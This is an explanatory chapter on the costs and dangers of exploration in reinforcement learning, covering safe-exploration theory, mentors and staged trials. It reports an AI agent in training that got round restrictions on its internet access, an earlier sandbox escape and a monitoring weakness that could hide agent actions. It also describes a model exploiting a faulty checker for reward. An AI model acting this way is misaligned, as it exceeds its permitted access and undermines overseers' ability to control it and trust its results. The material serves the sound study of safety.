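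Practice seems to do little for a language model without pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded models at random, regardless of whether their answers were right. Early in a model's pretraining, this achieved almost nothing. At a later stage, when the model solved 13.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Results varied widely across the eight runs, four of which reached between 59% and 77.5%. A random reward contains no information about arithmetic, so these gains must have come from something the model had already learned. A rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught the model anything. Correct rewards do contribute something during the part of pretraining when random rewards don't yet work, since they began to raise accuracy earlier.

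Another criticism of trial and error is that its signal carries little information. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, however long the answer. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt yields about 0.011 bits on average. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. If it gives the true next token a probability of one quarter, that token carries two bits, and at that rate 6,500 tokens carry 13,000. When a long answer fails, the result also doesn't show which step was wrong, so training makes the good steps less likely along with the bad ones.

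However, the single bit shows whether the model's own answer works. The 13,000 bits are about what somebody wrote, and no amount of such data is guaranteed to include that information, just as ten million trips by the main road provide no information about the lane. Denser feedback can help where it is available. In the lake game, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every action, and rewards based on these values made the model much better when it had few turns. On a benchmark of tool use, where nobody can calculate such values, methods that tried to estimate each step's contribution did no better than GRPO.

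Developers can use both text and trial and error. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends choosing extra training text that teaches the basic skills later practice will need, even if other text would raise test scores more at that point. Practice can then combine and strengthen those skills. This fits the experiments in which 1% of the right text, or worked solutions to 20 problems, determined whether practice worked.

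Silver and Sutton's proposal covers much more than mathematics, but most of the evidence so far comes from tasks where a program can easily check the result. ARC Prize Foundation notes that building such checkers is expensive. For many tasks, such as running a business or treating a patient, the only real check is to act and see what happens, and a failed attempt does much more harm than wasting computing time.

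## The costs of exploration

Even if a failed attempt wastes only computing time, a learner may need very many attempts, because one score at the end of a long task is weak evidence about any single step. Suppose a robot assembles a device in 100 steps, each of which independently works 99% of the time, so that 36.6% of its attempts succeed. A new grip makes step 40 work every time, which raises the success rate to 37.0%. If the robot learns only whether the finished device works, it needs about 130,000 attempts with each grip to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of that improvement. If a sensor checks step 40 directly, 300 attempts with the new grip and no failure at that step are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. At a minute per attempt, the test with the sensor takes five hours instead of three months for each grip.

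The robot can vary other steps in the same attempts, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole exercise 100 times. The same calculation applies to a language model that gets one score per answer. At 5,000 tokens each, 130,000 answers come to 650 million tokens.

The game programs in the earlier sections could run that many trials because computers can run many copies of a game at once, much faster than people play. AlphaGo Zero ran over a trillion simulations in three days. Ten billion Atari frames, only part of what Agent57 needed, would take more than five years to play at the console's normal 60 frames a second. A robot arm can't move faster than its motors allow, it wears out, and somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt.

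A learner can spread the effort of exploration over many tasks by exploring before anyone has chosen a reward. Xiao and colleagues point to algorithms that do this with a polynomial number of samples. These algorithms collect data that cover the whole environment, and a standard planning method can then use the data to find a good policy for any reward. This makes sense for a robot that will do fifty jobs in the same kitchen, but a robot that will only wash dishes won't need much of what it learns about the cupboards.

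### Who bears the harm of a trial

In the earlier hospital example, 70% of patients would recover with the drug and 55% without it. If doctors run a trial with 100 patients in each group, about 15 people in the untreated group fail to recover who would have recovered with the drug. If 10,000 later patients get the drug because of the trial, 1,500 more of them recover. Regret adds up everyone's losses, so by that measure the trial is well worth running. But the 15 people who lose out are different people from the 1,500 who benefit, and if the drug had been harmful, the treated group would have been worse off instead.

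A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by assigning more patients to the better treatment as results come in, but it cannot adjust before then. If the hospital enrols 20 patients a month and needs six months to judge a recovery, it will have assigned about 120 patients by the time it gets the first result.

Unlike patients in a clinical trial, the people around a self-driving car cannot agree to take part in its experiments. Suppose a fleet of cars crosses a million junctions a day, tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre at one junction in a thousand, and causes a collision in 1% of these trials. The trials would then cause ten collisions a day. The company would get the data and its future passengers a better ride, but many of the people hurt would be pedestrians and cyclists. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that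 a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Yet if rewards are added together, with −1,000 for a crash and +1 for each smooth trip, a thousand smooth trips cancel out the crash.

### Two doors

A commuter who has a bad drive home on the back lane can take the main road the next day. Most regret guarantees depend on the learner being able to choose again like this after a bad choice.

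Now suppose a learner stands in front of two doors. Behind one is a room that pays 1 in every round for ever, and behind the other is a room that pays 0 for ever. Neither room has a way out, and the learner has no clue which door is which. Say it opens the left door with probability $p$. If the left door is the good one, its expected loss over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$, and if the right door is the good one, its expected loss is $pT$. When both cases are equally likely, the expected loss is

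$$\tfrac12(1-p)T+\tfrac12\,pT=\frac T2,$$

whatever $p$ is. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that this remains true even if the learner knows everything about the problem except which door is the good one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the same fact in terms of two possible worlds: every policy has a loss that grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of them. So no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

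In the example of the main road and the lane, the learner could tell the two worlds apart after five trials, which meant a few late evenings. Here it can tell them apart perfectly after a single trial, but by then it can no longer use what it learned.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and group the ways of avoiding it by their assumptions. Most theories assume that the learner can recover from every error. Fewer assume that it has enough prior knowledge to avoid the bad door, and fewer still assume that it can ask for help.

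Some theories avoid the problem by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. A learner in the bad room then counts as a complete success, because every action there gives a reward of 0 and it can't do better.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even an agent held to this lenient standard comes to harm. Their agent acts forever without restarts and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Value is a weighted average of future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

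The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the value never approaches 1. A value approaching 1 would mean near-maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls "incapacitated".

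The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to jump off a cliff but does so only a limited number of times.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent jumps one more time, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments.
3. In the second environment, the agent keeps missing a much better option, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. (This step uses No Heaven. If the agent's value were already close to 1, it would miss almost nothing by not jumping.) The agent must therefore keep jumping for as long as it has the opportunity, and the same goes for everything else it could do.
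4. If each jump has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, the chance of surviving $n$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 jumps and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

A slightly weaker version of the result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without the No Heaven assumption, their results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote, including one based on Thompson sampling. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

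The theorem puts little constraint on when any of this happens, so it also holds for an agent that tries each dangerous action once in a billion years. It covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, which no self-driving car has. An agent can also count as "incapacitated" without being harmed. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would use the word for a chess program, which has no means of destroying itself, and a learner that can't get out of its simulator is in a similar position.

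But the theorem does imply that where destruction stays possible, an agent can't be both safe and certain to become optimal whatever its environment turns out to be. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration is a fundamental problem that won't go away as AI advances. That seems right for anyone who insists on guaranteed optimality, but an engineer can settle for a self-driving car that never finds the very best way to drive.

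### Scores that nobody intended

A learner that explores may also find ways to earn reward that its designers did not anticipate. For example, the Go adversary got KataGo to end the game too early, and the reward did not distinguish this trick from good play.

Hard problems make this worse. Suppose that GRPO, the algorithm from the previous section, samples 16 answers to a hard problem and only one passes, by exploiting a fault in the checker. That answer scores 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each, so training pushes the model strongly towards exploiting the fault. If eight correct answers had also passed, the exploit would have scored only 0.88. The push towards it is therefore more than four times as strong when the model finds no correct answers.

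Designers can add a penalty for unwanted behaviour, but the learner has to try that behaviour before the penalty can discourage it. If it tries something forbidden once in every 10,000 attempts, a run of a million attempts will include about 100 such events, or fewer if the penalty prevents some. This is tolerable in a sealed simulator, but much less so if the learner is connected to the outside world.

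### The training pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI got around a restriction on its internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* relays the company's account. The agent's task was to find information about a particular person using a search tool and a stored copy of the web. When the tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines, looked for a ready-made answer, and then tested its network access. It found a gap and sent questions to a public chatbot.

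In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. There was confusion about whether it should have stopped, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models.

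OpenAI paused some training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be closed off, Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments. It also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. Anthropic said it decided on this delay independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. In any case, pretraining on text involves no exploration.

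The idea that exploration caused the September incident is an interpretation. The account documents what the agent did and in what order, and OpenAI classes behaviour that circumvents restrictions as misalignment. The agent's behaviour does look like trial and error, because it followed each failure with a different attempt. But this was a capable model working through a single task. It may have learned such persistence from text or in earlier training, and might behave the same way in ordinary use.

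OpenAI also said that the reward already correctly penalised this behaviour. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model broke out because doing so earned reward. Rewards for correct answers on other tasks may still have taught it to keep trying when its tools failed. Comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training would help test this. Reinforcement learning would be a likely cause if later copies looked for ways around the restriction more often than earlier ones, but not if all copies did so equally often.

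The wider record doesn't settle this question either. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, and that the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These claims concern agents and how OpenAI controlled them, and exploration during training may have had little to do with many of the incidents.

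### What reduces which cost

| Remedy | Costs it reduces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Time, harm, traps | Accuracy wherever the learner goes, and no way out |
| Constraints and known safe sets | Harm, traps | Knowledge of what is safe before the learner acts |
| Asking a supervisor | Harm, traps | A competent supervisor, and a learner that recognises unfamiliar situations |
| Staged trials | The number of people harmed | Problems that show up while the trial is still small |
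| Declining to explore | All the direct costs | A present policy that is good enough |

In a simulator, the learner can walk through the bad door, learn from it and start again. But simulators have faults, such as the maze walls that agents could walk through. Plaut and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet a situation that nobody prepared it for in the laboratory. OpenAI's stored copy of the web was a kind of simulator, and it failed at its boundary. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a company statement of 18 November, describes the rebuilt version, which has several layers of isolation around training and no connection to the live internet.

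Cohen and colleagues list several kinds of constraints on which actions a learner may try. One rule allows only actions that probably leave a way back to the present state, and another allows the learner to enter only states that resemble familiar ones. Either rule would keep a learner away from both doors. But the first rule allows a small risk at each step, and these risks add up. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being reversible, the chance that all of 100 steps are reversible is only 37%. To keep the total risk near 1%, each step needs a 99.99% chance.

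Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine two methods that provably satisfy safety limits the learner doesn't know at the start. Both need a policy known to be safe by some margin, regular resets, and a measurement of how unsafe each action was. A hospital may have such a policy in its standard treatment, but it cannot reset a patient. They also describe a method that learns from recorded runs which changes are permanent. If one state always comes before another and never after it, the method infers that the change can't be undone. It can't identify permanent changes that don't appear in the recorded runs.

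### Asking for help

Asking someone who knows the doors one question reduces the expected loss from $T/2$ to zero. But a learner that asks before every action is useless, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell study when a learner can avoid catastrophe while asking less and less often.

In their model, the learner sees a situation $x_t$ in each round and takes an action $y_t$. The number $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner wants to maximise the product

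$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ rounds. It never sees these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation, and regret is the gap between the mentor's product and the learner's.

The product makes this much harder than ordinary online learning, where only the average loss per round has to shrink to zero. Here, the total risk over all rounds has to shrink. If the risk is 1% a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% a round over a million, the average shrinks, but the learner is almost certain to suffer a catastrophe in both cases.

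To use the mentor's answers, the learner needs to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the learner is in situation $x$ but does what the mentor would do in situation $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. With $L=0.1$ and a distance of 0.05, the added risk is at most half a percentage point.

This alone isn't enough. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Roughly, the mentor may act differently in a great many small regions, and the learner can't ask about each of them. The mentor's policy therefore has to belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that even an opponent who picks every situation can force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner.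 (The technical name is finite Littlestone dimension.)

A cut-off, like the current at which a fuse blows, fails this condition because the opponent can always pick another current from the range still in doubt. But a cut-off is learnable if the opponent can choose only a spread-out distribution from which the exact current is drawn at random. Under either condition, the algorithm's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

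The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its algorithm mostly follows a method that works well when nothing can go badly wrong, and requests a mentor's help in unfamiliar situations. It needs no resets and can handle infinitely many states. Its reward is compared with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so walking through the bad door counts as a failure.

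Learning safely in this way is slow. The bound on total regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound averages about 0.03 per step over a million steps with one dimension, and 0.53 with ten. With ten dimensions, bringing that average down to 0.1 would take $10^{22}$ steps. The result proves that safe learning is possible, but a practical system would need much more structure than a measure of similarity.

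Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a small simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, an approximation of Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

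A supervisor could instead let the learner act and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the supervisor can recognise the danger. But they suspect that in complex environments people stay safe partly because some disastrous sequences of actions are too complicated and unfamiliar for them to try. If a learner proposed such a sequence, the supervisor might see nothing wrong with it. The September incident shows a more ordinary difficulty, since the run continued for two and a half hours even though a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

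### Staged trials

A staged trial starts small and grows only if nothing goes wrong. If 3,000 people use a new system without harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 0.1%. Among a million users, up to 1,000 could still be harmed. The first stage also misses any harm that takes years to appear, or that arises only when the system becomes more capable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now. According to IT之家, the company accepts that the process will slow its releases.

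InfoCom reports on a proposal that OpenAI's leaders published around the start of December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious flaw if the measure is meant to help decide when trial and error has made a model too capable for its present safeguards. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

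Each stage also depends on monitoring. The Straits Times reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. ITPro reports that METR will also assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control doesn't help people decide sooner to give that order, which came late in September.

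### Declining to explore

Sometimes the best decision is to stop trying new things. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent weights each reward 0.9 times as much as the one before.

At the start, there is a 25% chance that the risky action already gives a reward of 1. One trial followed by the better action is worth $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45\approx0.59$, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the risky action will never give a reward is now 102 in 103. Another trial is worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that weighs its options correctly never takes the risky action again. It may be wrong, and if so it will never find out. Cohen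 and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

A learner that cannot adapt its actions to what it finds may need exponentially more episodes, as with the combination lock. Xiao and colleagues also show that if the task never ends and the goal is to maximize long-run average reward, no finite amount of data from a logging policy fixed in advance is enough in the worst case.

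A company that holds back alone may also fall behind its competitors. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its autumn pause hurt it competitively and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

Declining to explore can also harm people, although nobody can identify which ones. Without a trial, doctors who had only the hospital's misleading totals might well stop using the drug. If they did, then among the next 10,000 patients, about 1,500 who would have recovered with the drug would not recover.
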